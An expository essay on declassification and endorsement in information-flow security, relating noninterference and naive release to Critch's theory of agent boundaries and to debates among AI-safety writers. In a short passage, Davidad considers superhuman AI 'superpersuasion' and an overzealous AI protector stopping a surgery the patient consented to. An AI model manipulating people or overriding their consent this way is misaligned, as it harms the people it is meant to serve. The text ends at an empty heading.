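# Declassification and endorsement as models of permitted crossings of an agent's boundary

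## What are an agent boundary, a declassification and an endorsement?

In computer security, declassification lets some secret information become less secret, and endorsement lets a system treat data as more trusted than its source. Researchers devised both operations because the simplest rules for protecting information forbid things that useful programs have to do. Theories that define an agent, such as a person or a cell, by a boundary that information should not cross face a similar difficulty.

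A visit to the doctor can involve both kinds of crossing. A patient tells her doctor that she has fainted twice this month. The doctor advises her to halve the dose of her blood-pressure tablets, and she does. The doctor now knows something that only the patient knew, and she now takes a dose based on the doctor's judgment. A rule that nothing private to her may affect what anyone else observes would have prevented her from mentioning the fainting, and a rule that nothing from outside may affect her decisions would have prevented her from acting on the advice, however good it was. Both rules would apply even though she wanted both crossings to happen.

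### Noninterference

Computer scientists call a precise version of such a rule noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of people who share a system. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, one removes the first group's commands from a history of commands and runs the rest. Noninterference holds if, for every possible history, the second group sees the same output as it would if all the commands were run.

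This definition is strict. Suppose one group can create, write and delete a file, and the policy is that none of this may interfere with a particular user. If the file did not exist at the start, that user must keep getting the answer that it does not exist, whatever the group has done with it since. Goguen and Meseguer meant the definition to cover entirely manual systems as well as computers, which is some encouragement for applying it to people, though a manual office system is still very different from a mind.

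Later researchers restated the idea for a single program. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, sorts a program's variables into two levels, secret and public. Write μ ~ ν when two memories μ and ν agree on every public variable, and write μ′ and ν′ for the memories that the program leaves behind after starting from each. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all μ and ν from which it finishes,

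μ ~ ν implies μ′ ~ ν′.

In practice one varies the secrets, holds everything public fixed, and looks for any difference in the public result. This program passes:

```
public := 0
if secret is odd then secret := 1
```

Whether `secret` starts at 4 or at 5, `public` ends at 0. Change one word in the second line and the program fails:

```
public := 0
if secret is odd then public := 1
```

Now `public` ends at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second, so anyone who reads it learns whether the secret number is odd. The program never copies `secret` into `public`, as `public := secret` would. The information escapes through the choice of branch, which researchers call an implicit flow. When `secret` is 4, the second line does nothing, but the reader still learns that the number is even. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that confidentiality is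 a property of the whole set of a program's possible runs, so watching one run cannot establish it.

Nobody can try every pair of memories, so automatic checkers work from the program's text. They reject any line that assigns an expression containing a secret variable to a public one, and any assignment to a public variable inside a branch whose test contains a secret. Smith gives a proof that every program that passes these checks satisfies noninterference. The checks also reject some programs that satisfy it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a program that changes a public variable only if a secret number is greater than itself. The checker rejects this program even though the change can never happen.

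The definition also assumes that an observer sees only the final values of public variables. Smith describes a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever its secret is, but that took twice as long on one server when the secret was zero, because of how the machine stored recently used data. Someone who timed the program would learn something about the secret that the definition ignores. Any claim that a boundary holds therefore depends on what outsiders are assumed to be able to observe.

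The rule for what comes in is older. Kenneth Biba set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study by the research corporation MITRE for the US Air Force. Military policy already kept information from moving from secret files to less secret ones, and Biba reversed that policy to guard against sabotage. Under his strict version, a program may read only data at least as trusted as itself, and may write only to data no more trusted than itself. He proved that under this policy, information passing along any chain of programs can never end up somewhere more trusted than where it began. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the symmetry by saying that confidentiality stops information from reaching the wrong destinations, while integrity stops it from coming from the wrong sources.

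Biba's policy governs reading and writing. As a form of noninterference, the requirement is that varying the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted outputs. This program passes:

```
trusted := 10
if untrusted > 5 then untrusted := 0
```

This one fails:

```
trusted := 10
if untrusted > 5 then trusted := 0
```

In the failing program, whoever supplies the untrusted number decides whether `trusted` ends up as 10 or 0. If `trusted` were the patient's dose and `untrusted` were the doctor's opinion of it, the rule would forbid what happened in the consulting room.

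The symmetry is limited because a system can ruin its own integrity without outside influence, as Sabelfeld and Myers point out, by computing something wrongly. Biba had already illustrated this with threats to a person's physical integrity. An attacker with a knife and poison hidden in food are external threats, while neglect of one's own body is an internal one. He left internal threats to other methods and dealt with external ones by controlling sources, for example by not hiring likely poisoners as cooks. Integrity in this sense concerns where an influence came from, so data from an impeccable source can still be false. People also accept knives from surgeons and food from cooks, so banning both entirely would deprive them of surgery and meals.

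### Labels and the direction of flow

To apply either rule, a system needs a record of which data is secret and which is trusted. A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of data. An integrity label records who may have influenced it, and so how far to trust it. The two labels have to be separate because how secret data is doesn't determine how far to trust it. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so it can hardly be secret, but military planners would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to alter it. An anonymous tip to the police is the opposite case, because it is secret but not yet trusted.

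Information may flow freely towards more secrecy and towards less trust. A program may copy the route database into a secret file, or into a scratch file that anyone can edit. Nothing may flow the other way. With two levels of each kind, the permitted flows are these:

| Data that starts as | may flow freely to data that is |
|---|---|
| public and trusted | of any kind |
| secret and trusted | secret, whether trusted or untrusted |
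| public and untrusted | untrusted, whether public or secret |
| secret and untrusted | secret and untrusted only |

When a program combines data, the result gets the stricter label. The sum of a secret number and a public one is secret, and a conclusion that rests on one trusted report and one untrusted report is untrusted. Labels therefore become stricter over a long computation. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this "label creep" in systems that work out labels while a program runs, where results end up labeled too sensitive for their intended use.

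Practical systems seldom use only two levels. Their labels name principals, which are people, programs or organisations that can own information, supply it or authorize its release. For example, the label on a medical record might permit the patient and her doctor to read the record, and also indicate that only the doctor has contributed to it.

### Why useful programs break the rule

A password checker cannot satisfy noninterference and still do its job. Suppose someone guesses "heron". The checker accepts if the stored password is "heron" and refuses if it is "otter", so its public answer depends on the secret, which noninterference forbids. Even a refusal reveals something, because it rules out one possible password. A checker would satisfy noninterference only if its answer to a given guess were the same for every stored password, and then it would be useless. The checker also breaks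 the integrity rule, because a string typed by a stranger determines whether the system grants access to an account.

Publishing an average salary also violates noninterference, because the average depends on every individual salary, and those are secret. If three employees earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the firm publishes an average of 40,000. If the highest salary rises to 80,000, the published average becomes 50,000. This dependence is the reason for publishing the average. Sabelfeld and Sands list this case and the password checker among programs that noninterference rejects, together with a sale in which the buyer receives secret information after paying. Smith adds census totals, which would be useless if they did not depend on private returns.

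Smith agrees that people accept small leaks like these in practice, but doubts that a rule can allow them without giving a malicious program a loophole. The doubt seems right, because small leaks can add up to a large one. One refusal at a cash machine rules out only one of 10,000 four-digit codes, but a thief who can keep guessing needs at most 9,999 refusals to know the code.

### Declassification and endorsement

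The remedy that most systems adopted is the downgrade: an explicit relabelling that permits a flow noninterference would forbid. Declassification is the downgrade for confidentiality, and in a program it looks like this:

```
public := declassify(secret)
```

Endorsement is the downgrade for integrity:

```
trusted := endorse(untrusted)
```

Neither operation alters the data. If `secret` holds 4, `public` will also hold 4, as it would after a plain assignment, and `secret` keeps its label. But because the programmer has declared the flow, a checker that would have refused the plain assignment accepts this one. A programmer can also declassify only part of the information. The payroll program needs only `published := declassify(average(salaries))`, which leaves every salary as secret as before, at least according to its label. Endorsement doesn't make the data it relabels more accurate. *Nonmalleable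 Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Whether that is wise depends on facts outside the program.

The password checker needs both an endorsement and a declassification. In Cecchetti and colleagues' version, one line endorses the guess, the next compares it with the password, and the last declassifies the yes-or-no result. They present this version as a warning because its endorsement can let in an attacker who does not know the password.

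Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a system no longer has noninterference once it permits downgrades. Sabelfeld and Sands compare declassification to a hole in the policy, and note that the guarantee weakens as declassifications multiply. They also propose testing any definition of security that allows declassification by whether it still requires noninterference of programs that contain none. What a system guarantees where a program does declassify is much less obvious, and a good part of the research since has addressed that question.

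### The boundary of a living system

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, looks for a definition of a boundary that would fit both a cell with its membrane and a nation with its border. He divides the world into four parts. The viscera are the inside of the system. The active boundary is the part of its surface that the viscera mainly control, and amounts to the system's actions. The passive boundary is the part that the outside mainly controls, and amounts to its perceptions. Everything else is the environment. For the patient, the viscera would include her organs and private thoughts, the active boundary her speech and movements, and the passive boundary her eyes, ears and skin. The doctor belongs to the environment. The parts need not occupy separate regions of space. Critch also requires that the viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep the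 arrangement going.

In the ideal case, influence travels inward only through perception and outward only through action. Two quantities measure how far a real system departs from this. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the viscera or the actions without passing through perception. It measures how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next viscera and actions when its present viscera, actions and perceptions are already known. Exfiltration is the information that gets from the viscera into the environment or the perceptions without passing through action. Critch calls a boundary perfect, as an information boundary, when both quantities are zero.

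These measures and noninterference give different results for the consultation. The patient's remark left through her speech and the doctor's advice arrived through her hearing, so neither need add to exfiltration or infiltration. Noninterference makes no exception for these channels, so her remark, which varies with what she privately knows, is a leak. An operation under anaesthetic does add to infiltration, because the scalpel changes her viscera without going through her perceptions. But infiltration alone might not distinguish an operation she consented to from one performed after a stranger drugged her.

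Under both approaches, the rule therefore forbids some crossings that the person wants. One way to handle these is to keep the ban and list exceptions, such as surgery with consent or what a patient chooses to tell her doctor. But the theory then places no further limits on a listed crossing, even if the surgeon whom she allowed to repair one knee goes on to open the other. The alternative is a richer rule that sets conditions on every crossing, such as what may pass, who authorized it and whether an outsider could have steered the decision. A welcome crossing would then be one that meets the conditions, and a crossing that began with consent could still break them. Goguen and Meseguer leaned this way in 1982, when they included downgrading among the policies that a system's designers should state and verify. The richer rule is harder to apply to a person, because nobody has labelled the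 contents of a mind, and it is not obvious what would count as changing a label there or who would have the authority to do it.

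## How do accounts of agent boundaries treat welcome crossings?

Critch's two measures classify crossings by the route information takes, and neither contains a term for whether the person wanted the crossing. Several writers on boundaries have proposed ways to fix this, and political philosophers discussed permitted crossings long before they did.

### The two measures in bits

Both measures use mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In the conditional form, Mut(X ; Y | Z) is what Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Write V for the viscera, A for the active boundary, P for the passive boundary and E for the environment, with a subscript for the moment in time. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* then defines the measures as follows:

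Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Agg combines the values for all moments into a single number, and Critch lets it be an average, a discounted average or a maximum.

The terms after the bar are what an imagined observer already knows. Infiltration at one moment is the average number of bits by which learning the state of the environment improves the observer's prediction of the patient's next viscera and actions. Exfiltration measures, in the same way, how much learning her viscera improves the observer's prediction of the next perceptions and environment.

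Information that passes through perception or action scores zero because the observer already has it. Once the patient has heard the doctor's advice, it is part of Pₜ, and learning what the doctor is thinking does not help predict how the patient will respond.

### One secret, four ways out

Suppose the patient has privately decided whether to take a new tablet. Yes and no are equally likely across the histories in φ, and nothing outside her depends on the answer yet, so an outsider lacks exactly one bit. She might tell her doctor, or an impostor claiming to be her doctor. She might agree to a brain scan that we assume can read the answer, or someone might scan her in her sleep.

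When she speaks, the answer leaves her in two steps. At moment 0 it is only in her viscera. At moment 1 it is also in her speech, and at moment 2 the listener has heard it. Between moments 0 and 1 nothing in the environment changes with the answer, so exfiltration is 0. Between moments 1 and 2 the listener's memory comes to match the answer, but the observer already knows A₁, which contains the spoken words. The listener's memory therefore removes no uncertainty, and exfiltration is again 0. The impostor's lie doesn't change this calculation. It reached the patient through her hearing, so infiltration is also 0.

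The scan takes one step. At moment 0 the answer is in her viscera and her actions do not reveal it. At moment 1 it is also in the scanner's memory, which belongs to the environment. An observer who knows A₀, P₀ and E₀ is missing one bit about the answer before seeing the scanner's memory and none afterwards, so exfiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she agreed to the scan, A₀ includes the word "yes", but that doesn't reveal whether she will take a tablet, so exfiltration is still 1 bit.

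Taking the maximum over all moments, the four cases come out like this:

| How the answer gets out | Route | Exfiltration | Does she welcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tells her doctor | through speech | 0 bits | yes |
| She tells an impostor | through speech | 0 bits | no |
| She agrees to a scan | straight from the viscera | 1 bit | yes |
| Someone scans her in her sleep | straight from the viscera | 1 bit | no |

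The score depends entirely on the route, so adjusting the details does not give the two scans different scores. If Agg is an average over 1,000 moments, each scan scores 0.001 bits, which makes a single theft look trivial. One could also argue that electrical signals at the scalp belong to the active boundary, because the viscera mainly control them, but then both scans would score 0.

Infiltration comes a little closer to tracking consent, but only because informed consent involves knowing in advance what will happen. Suppose a surgeon removes an unconscious patient's appendix in half of the histories and leaves it in the rest. If nothing in the patient's own state reveals which, infiltration is 1 bit. If the surgeon told her the decision before the anaesthetic, her viscera already contain it, and the infiltration due to that decision falls to 0. Informed consent would therefore lower the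 score, but so would an attacker telling a victim exactly what was about to happen. An operation that takes place in every history also scores 0, since there is nothing left to predict, so the score depends partly on the choice of φ.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* is a plain-language account of Critch's theory by Chris Lakin, who has helped run workshops on boundaries. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration and compares exfiltration to mind-reading. He writes that people want to take information in and then decide what to do with it. A commenter on the post objects that assurance against being hijacked through an unexpected channel "doesn't help very much" if the expected channel remains open.

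### Crossings that follow a system's own decisions

Critch does not regard every crossing as a violation. His example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled organisms that he names Alex and Bailey, which open their boundaries to exchange DNA. He explains why this could be acceptable using a decision rule, a function that takes a system's present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for its next viscera and actions. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and the rule leads Bailey to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

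This distinguishes the two scans, because the patient who agreed did so by her own decision rule, while the sleeping patient's rule was not used. It does not distinguish the doctor from the impostor, because the patient's rule operated normally both times.

Critch also does not state the idea precisely enough. He shows that a decision rule describes a system perfectly only when infiltration is zero, because the rule does not take the environment as an input. Infiltration need not be zero during the exchange, since Bailey's next viscera depend on which DNA Alex sends. The exchange therefore cannot follow Bailey's rule in the sense that the rule predicts the whole outcome. It might follow the rule in a weaker sense, where the rule predicts that Bailey will open up but not what Alex will send. But then anything else Alex sent through the opening would also follow the rule.

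Viruses illustrate this difficulty. A comment under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) notes that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets some of them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The commenter could not distinguish the two without mentioning the cell's preferences. Critch wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences, so he hoped to avoid sorting the four cases by whether the agent wanted the crossing, which is the obvious way to do it. He argues that outsiders can often measure a flow of information directly but can only infer a preference from behaviour.

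### Piercing as prediction error

In replies to the same post, the AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad offered a different test, which compares two models of a person and her surroundings. In the first, influence crosses her boundary only through perception and action. The second divides the world into the same parts but allows influence to pass between any of them. Davidad uses "pierce" to mean making the first model's predictions worse, relative to those of the best model of the second kind, than they would otherwise have been.

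Davidad's test is closer to Critch's measure than it looks. Critch suggests, as one way to measure a model's error, the average number of extra bits of surprise it produces compared with the true probabilities. Measured that way, for influence coming in, the gap in error between the best models of the two kinds is exactly infiltration. The main differences are that Davidad's test counts only the error that an action causes, so an omission never pierces a boundary, and that his first model describes typical people in typical situations, within what he calls "operating conditions".

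Davidad's answers to a reader's questions about seven cases show how the test works. Distracting someone by talking to her probably doesn't pierce her boundary, because the model allows for ordinary speech, though a sound that damaged her would. Destroying her food sources almost surely doesn't pierce it, and refusing her a cure definitely doesn't, so Davidad would need separate goals to secure things like food and clean water. Encasing her house in concrete while she is inside probably does pierce it, because the model predicts that people can walk to a nearby street. But if she were already a prisoner, more concrete would add no prediction error. Giving her food she would have bought anyway is probably fine, provided she has the usual control over whether to accept it.

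The proviso about food is nearly a consent condition. Otherwise the answers depend on what is normal, which is a poor guide to what the agent welcomes. The prisoner gets no protection against another wall because the prediction already includes her confinement. An ordinary lie would presumably also fall within normal operating conditions, so the impostor's crossing would again not count as a violation.

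Davidad saw the same trouble with advertising. He wrote that offering someone a bad trade that she will accept because of another person's advertisement definitely does not pierce her boundary, but showing her the advertisement might. It depends on whether the advertisement affects her decisions in a way typical of human interaction. An unprecedented stimulus would pierce the boundary, but he considered existing patterns in advertising "already pretty bad" and called this a weak point of the concept.

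He thought the theory needed extra criteria to prevent psychological harm, including harm from "superpersuasion", persuasion far stronger than people normally meet. One option was to stop autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people at all, but that would block much welcome advice along with the manipulation. Another was to adopt a definition of deception, but that would require modelling mental states as beliefs about the world, which he did not think was completely accurate scientifically. Persuasion is an equally difficult case for endorsement, because a persuaded person has usually accepted what she was told.

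### Violating a boundary and dissolving it

Lakin later distinguished violating a boundary, which leaves the agent able to govern what happens inside it, from the more severe case of dissolving the boundary, which ends that ability. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm without permission is a violation, as is stealing an object from a house or entering a closed country illegally. Injecting a deadly poison is a dissolution, as is burning the house down or invading the country and overthrowing its government. Lakin argues that preventing dissolution matters more for keeping agents safe.

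That seems right as a matter of priorities, but a crossing's severity doesn't determine whether it is welcome, since the saline injection is unwelcome despite being mild and a patient may welcome a drastic operation. One reader asked how Lakin would classify persuading someone to accept a vaccine, or eating a host's food after being invited to dinner. Another doubted that the two categories could be kept separate, because saline injections several times a day, or thefts so frequent that a householder could never accumulate any property, might amount to dissolution even though each one is minor.

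A third comment is more useful for the impostor case. It describes a membrane as a filter that the agent both maintains and configures. Manipulation can then do harm without breaking anything, by leading the agent to configure the filter to admit harmful things. In the patient's case, the filter controls what information goes out. Her speech and her decision rule both worked as usual, but a lie had changed whom she was willing to tell. Detecting that would require examining how the settings came to change, which neither of Critch's measures covers.

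### Consent in Nozick's moral space

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy, describes a line around each person in "moral space" that limits what others may do to her. For John Locke, her natural rights determine where the line runs, and other philosophers would draw it on other grounds. Nozick writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." A person may do to herself what would cross her boundary if somebody else did it without her consent. She may also permit others to do such things to her, even things she cannot do herself, which would include removing her appendix.

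Locke held that a person cannot permit others to do to her what she has no right to do to herself. Since he thought nobody has a right to commit suicide, her permission could not make it acceptable to kill her. Nozick disagreed and thought she could permit anything unless she had taken on an obligation to a third party not to. Their disagreement bears on Lakin's distinction because euthanasia dissolves a boundary with its owner's consent. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between Lakin and Davidad, asks whether euthanasia would always be a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. Neither infiltration nor any other measure in bits can settle that question.

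Nozick also considers whether paying people afterwards could replace asking them first. By full compensation he means enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed. He objects that this would give the person who crosses the whole benefit of the exchange, when the victim might have bargained for a share. It would also make people afraid. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger threatened to break that person's own arm some time in the next month, and promised $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month jumping at noises. Nozick thinks that a system of prior consent raises no such fear, because anyone who worries about consenting foolishly can bind himself in advance not to consent. For a theory of welcome crossings, this is a reason to look for permission beforehand and not to settle for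 evidence that the person was content afterwards.

Nozick's rule permits the scan that the patient agreed to and rules out the one done in her sleep. It can also handle the impostor if consent based on a lie does not count as voluntary, but someone would still have to specify which lies matter. Under this rule, however, nobody could find the boundary just by measuring flows of information. One critic of Lakin's post argues that people would constantly have to cross a membrane drawn around an agent's entire state, so the theory would reduce to implied consent and the membrane would add nothing to it. Lakin is more guarded about consent than Nozick. In a comment under his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he agreed that a surgeon does nothing wrong if the patient has consented, but added, without giving a list, that in many other cases consent does not cancel a violation.

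### Boundary protocols

Davidad wants a formal counterpart to this kind of permission, which he calls a "boundary protocol" and credits to Critch. His example in the dialogue with Lakin is a patient who consents to a surgeon cutting through her skin to remove a tumour. In his plans, an AI system protects people's boundaries to guard them against harm. Without boundary protocols, he says, an overzealous protector could stop the blade, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could prevent this. Lakin's compilation includes an earlier account of those plans, in which Davidad accepted that such a system probably could not ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary.

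In February 2024, Davidad said that Critch's full idea, if it worked, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries. But he did not see how to fill in the mathematics, and hoped Critch could do so with help from participants in an upcoming workshop. Later that month, Lakin wrote that Critch had not yet published anything about the idea online.

Another workshop that April covered the mathematics of boundaries. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's account, describes discussions that kept stalling because people meant different things by more basic words such as "system" and "dynamics". It uses the phrase "boundary protocol" once, for how a party host decides when to allow violations. No formal definition seems to have appeared since, so the central repair still has only a name and some examples.

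Critch's published hints are informal. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries, and suspects there is a theorem to prove about this. He also recommends the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a direct account of how a powerful institution should treat the people it studies.

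Critch's fullest example, from a later post, is an electrician. A householder normally stands between her home and the outside world. When she lets an electrician in, the job becomes a new boundary. The electrician may affect her home and the rest of her life, but only through the repairs she agreed to. An electrician who rigged her thermostat to send emails from her account would cross that boundary, despite touching only electrical equipment. A protocol would have to define the job precisely enough to exclude the emails. It would also have to tolerate some departures from the job, because Critch thinks the householder can just laugh if the electrician overhears her on the phone and joins in with a joke.

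## Why not simply exempt authorized crossings from the rule?

The simplest way to permit authorized crossings is to keep noninterference and waive it whenever someone authorizes a release. Sabelfeld and Sands formalize this idea as a security definition called naive release. A program satisfies it if, for any two runs that start with the same public inputs, either the runs look alike to the public observer or at least one executes a declassification.

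*A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (Grimm, Maillard and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly this condition in a "very simple model" of declassification. The model adds one bit to a program's memory to record whether a release has happened. Two runs pass if either has set the bit, or if they end with the same public data whenever they started with the same public data. The model is only a small illustration in a paper about proof methods, but it shows how natural the exemption looks.

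### One release excuses another

Suppose the patient allows her clinic to tell the driving licence office whether she has fainted. She is also pregnant, and has not allowed the clinic to tell anyone. The office can read two variables, `letter` and `postscript`, and the clinic runs this program:

```
letter := declassify(fainted)
postscript := pregnant
```

The second line copies a secret into a public variable. Naive release would reject that line on its own, because two runs that differ only in `pregnant` produce different postscripts and neither run declassifies anything. Adding the first line makes naive release accept the whole program, because every run then executes a declassification and no runs are left to compare.

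The postscript passes whatever the clinic declassifies. If the first line were `letter := declassify(7)`, the postscript would still pass, even though the patient would have authorized nothing, since 7 is not a secret. The order doesn't matter either. A clinic that sent the postscript on Monday and the authorized letter on Tuesday would also satisfy naive release, because the definition exempts any run that executes a declassification at some point.

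The exchange between Critch's paramecia raised the same problem. A similar exemption for endorsement would be no better, because once the patient had endorsed her doctor's advice about one dose, a stranger's input could determine any of her other decisions without breaking the rule.

### Principles for judging a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for checking definitions of security that allow declassification. Naive release passes three of them.

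**Semantic consistency.** Take any part of a program that contains no declassification, and rewrite it without changing what it does. The program should stay secure if it was secure before, and insecure if it was insecure. These two lines do the same thing, so a definition that accepts one must accept the other:

```
public := secret - secret
public := 0
```

An automatic checker would reject the first line, which is acceptable for a checker but not for the definition it is meant to enforce. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that any definition built on an automatic check must violate the principle in some cases, because no procedure can list all the pairs of programs that behave alike. Whether two programs behave alike also depends on the observer, so a faster version of a program is not equivalent if outsiders can time it. Naive release satisfies the principle, since the rewriting changes neither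 what the observer sees nor whether a run reaches a declassification.

**Conservativity**, the test mentioned earlier, requires that security be the same as noninterference when a program contains no declassification. A definition must reject `public := secret` and accept `public := 0`. Naive release passes because its waiver never applies to programs without declassification. This is a weak test, as Sabelfeld and Sands acknowledge, because anyone can build it into a definition by calling a program secure if it either satisfies noninterference or contains a declassification and meets some other policy, however lax.

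**Monotonicity of release.** Adding a declassification to a secure program should not make it insecure. This can fail in a surprising way:

```
if secret = 42 then public := declassify(public)
else public := public
```

Both branches leave `public` unchanged, so the program leaks nothing. But some definitions assume that an observer notices every declassification, whatever its content. Under that assumption the observer learns whether the secret is 42, so the program counts as insecure, though it would count as secure without the word `declassify`. Naive release avoids this problem because adding a declassification can only increase the number of runs that are exempt. But it is too permissive, since declassifying the number 7 at the start of any program makes that program count as secure.

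**Non-occlusion** is the principle that a declassification should not mask other leaks. Naive release fails even the clinic's program, which is about the smallest possible test of it.

Sabelfeld and Sands add a more specific version, the trailing-attack test. Appending an insecure program with fresh variables to a secure program that terminates should not produce a secure program. Their example is a password checker that declassifies the result of one comparison and then leaks an unrelated secret. The variables have to be fresh because the first program might otherwise make the leak harmless, for instance by setting `pregnant` to 0 before the postscript copies it. The first program has to terminate because code after an endless loop never runs. The clinic's letter is secure and terminates, and the postscript is insecure and uses other variables, so naive release fails this test too.

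Non-occlusion is the principle that matters most for the exemption, but it is hard to state exactly. Lux and Mantel (2008), in *Who Can Declassify?*, point out that a formal version would itself be a definition of secure information flow, and somebody would then have to check that definition for occlusion. They offer two tests that can be made precise:

- *Noninterference up-to*: if a monitor halts the program whenever it is about to declassify something, the program must satisfy noninterference.
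- *Persistence*: whatever part of a secure program remains to be run must also be secure. A weaker form requires this only immediately after a declassification.

Naive release fails both. If the postscript comes first, it leaks before the monitor acts. If the letter comes first, the only line left after it is one that naive release itself rejects.

### Exceptions and downgrades

Naive release treats a declassification as an exception, which switches the rule off for any run that contains one. A downgrade should instead say what the observer may learn and go on forbidding everything else. In the notation used earlier for noninterference, the exception is:

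μ ~ ν implies μ′ ~ ν′, unless one of the two runs declassifies something.

One simple form of downgrade is:

μ ~ ν implies μ′ ~ ν′, whenever μ and ν agree on the released information.

In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) writes permissions in this second way, as assumptions inside the program that two runs agree on a given value. Delimited release, explained in the next section, also builds on this approach.

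The clinic's program has four possible starting points, because the patient has either fainted or not and is either pregnant or not. These form six pairs. Noninterference compares all six. Naive release compares none, because every run sends the letter. A downgrade that releases only `fainted` compares the two pairs in which fainting is the same and pregnancy differs.

| Rule | Pairs compared | The letter alone | The letter and the postscript |
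|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | 6 | rejects | rejects |
| Naive release | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| Downgrade of `fainted` | 2 | accepts | rejects |

Only the downgrade matches what the patient agreed to. It also generalises noninterference, as conservativity requires. If the clinic releases nothing, every pair trivially agrees on the released information, so all six comparisons apply and the rule is the same as noninterference. Each release then removes only the pairs that differ in the information it covers. Naive release is also the same as noninterference when nothing is released, but a single declassification that every run executes removes all six comparisons.

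Another option is to keep the waiver but narrow what triggers it. Under the definition in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the comparison of two runs stops only after a "relevant" declassification, one that shows the observer a difference between them. Suppose the patient has fainted in both runs but is pregnant in only one. The letter is the same in both, so the comparison continues and catches the leak in the postscript. The paper uses an almost identical two-line program to answer the worry that a legitimate release might hide a later leak.

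Their definition also takes account of who receives the release. Suppose the clinic declassifies the fainting to her insurer's private file and then copies it into the letter without permission:

```
insurer_file := declassify(fainted)
letter := fainted
```

The licence office cannot read the insurer's file, so the first line does not count as relevant for the office. The comparison continues to the second line, where it detects the leak. Permission to tell the insurer therefore doesn't excuse telling the office, which matches how most people understand a confidence.

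A further difference from naive release concerns declassifications that happen in only one of the two runs:

```
if pregnant then letter := declassify(1)
else letter := 0
```

This program declassifies only the number 1, but the letter reveals whether she is pregnant. Naive release accepts the program because a declassification in either run is enough. Menz and colleagues never count a one-sided declassification as relevant. They reason that if two runs look alike to the observer at the start and only one declassifies, the program must have branched on a secret, so the presence or absence of the release leaks information.

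### When a definition may break a principle

Sabelfeld and Sands call their principles sanity checks and say that not every declassification policy has to satisfy them. They treat a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability, which the definition's proposer should be able to explain. The checks exposed anomalies in their own earlier definitions that had gone unnoticed. Other kinds of mistakes are also common. For example, Naumann corrects a 2018 framework whose published proof had a significant flaw, this time with a computer-checked proof.

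Admissibility, a definition Mads Dam and Pablo Giambiagi developed for security protocols, violates semantic consistency by design. Its policies name the functions through which a secret may leave, such as a particular encryption function `f`. A program that outputs `f(secret)` is admissible. If `f` returns its input unchanged, a program that outputs `secret` directly behaves the same way but isn't admissible. Sabelfeld and Sands accept that some policies deliberately concern a program's form. People have such policies too. For example, someone might want everything she tells a newspaper to go through her lawyer, and could reasonably object if her brother called the newspaper directly, even if the lawyer would have passed on the same words.

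A policy can also violate monotonicity for a good reason. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy under which a program may declassify an encrypted message or its key, but not both. A program that releases the key violates this policy if it also contains a declassification of the message, even one that reveals nothing. Deleting that harmless declassification would make the program comply. The policy is still sensible, because two releases that are safe separately can be damaging together, just as someone might tell a stranger her workplace or her first name, but not both.

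Giving up non-occlusion costs more. Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld (2020), in *VERONICA*, present a method for proving that programs with several parts running at once do not leak. Under their definition, an observer may learn something new only when a declassification occurs, and every declassification must comply with a stated policy. The definition does not directly limit how much the observer learns at that moment. They say that it satisfies all the principles except non-occlusion, and illustrate the gap with a policy that lets a program release a person's day and month of birth but not the year:

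```
if birth_year > 2000 then public := declassify(birth_day)
else public := declassify(birth_month)
```

Each release complies with the policy. But if the program publishes 14, the number must be a day, since there is no fourteenth month, and the reader learns that the person was born after 2000. The program's choice of which permitted fact to publish has revealed something the policy forbids it to disclose. Schoepe and colleagues show that their definition can limit what leaks, as long as the program never branches on a secret that the policy protects.

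## How can a permission state what may cross, where and when?

The birthday policy listed the facts a program could release, but did not limit how the program chose between them. A policy for card numbers can have a similar gap. Suppose a shop may log four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if the policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time. Four purchases would then expose a 16-digit number.

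Permissions can be classified along four dimensions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Most definitions restrict one dimension tightly and the others loosely, and an attacker can exploit any one of the loose ones. The next section covers who controls a release, which depends on what an attacker can change.

### What may cross

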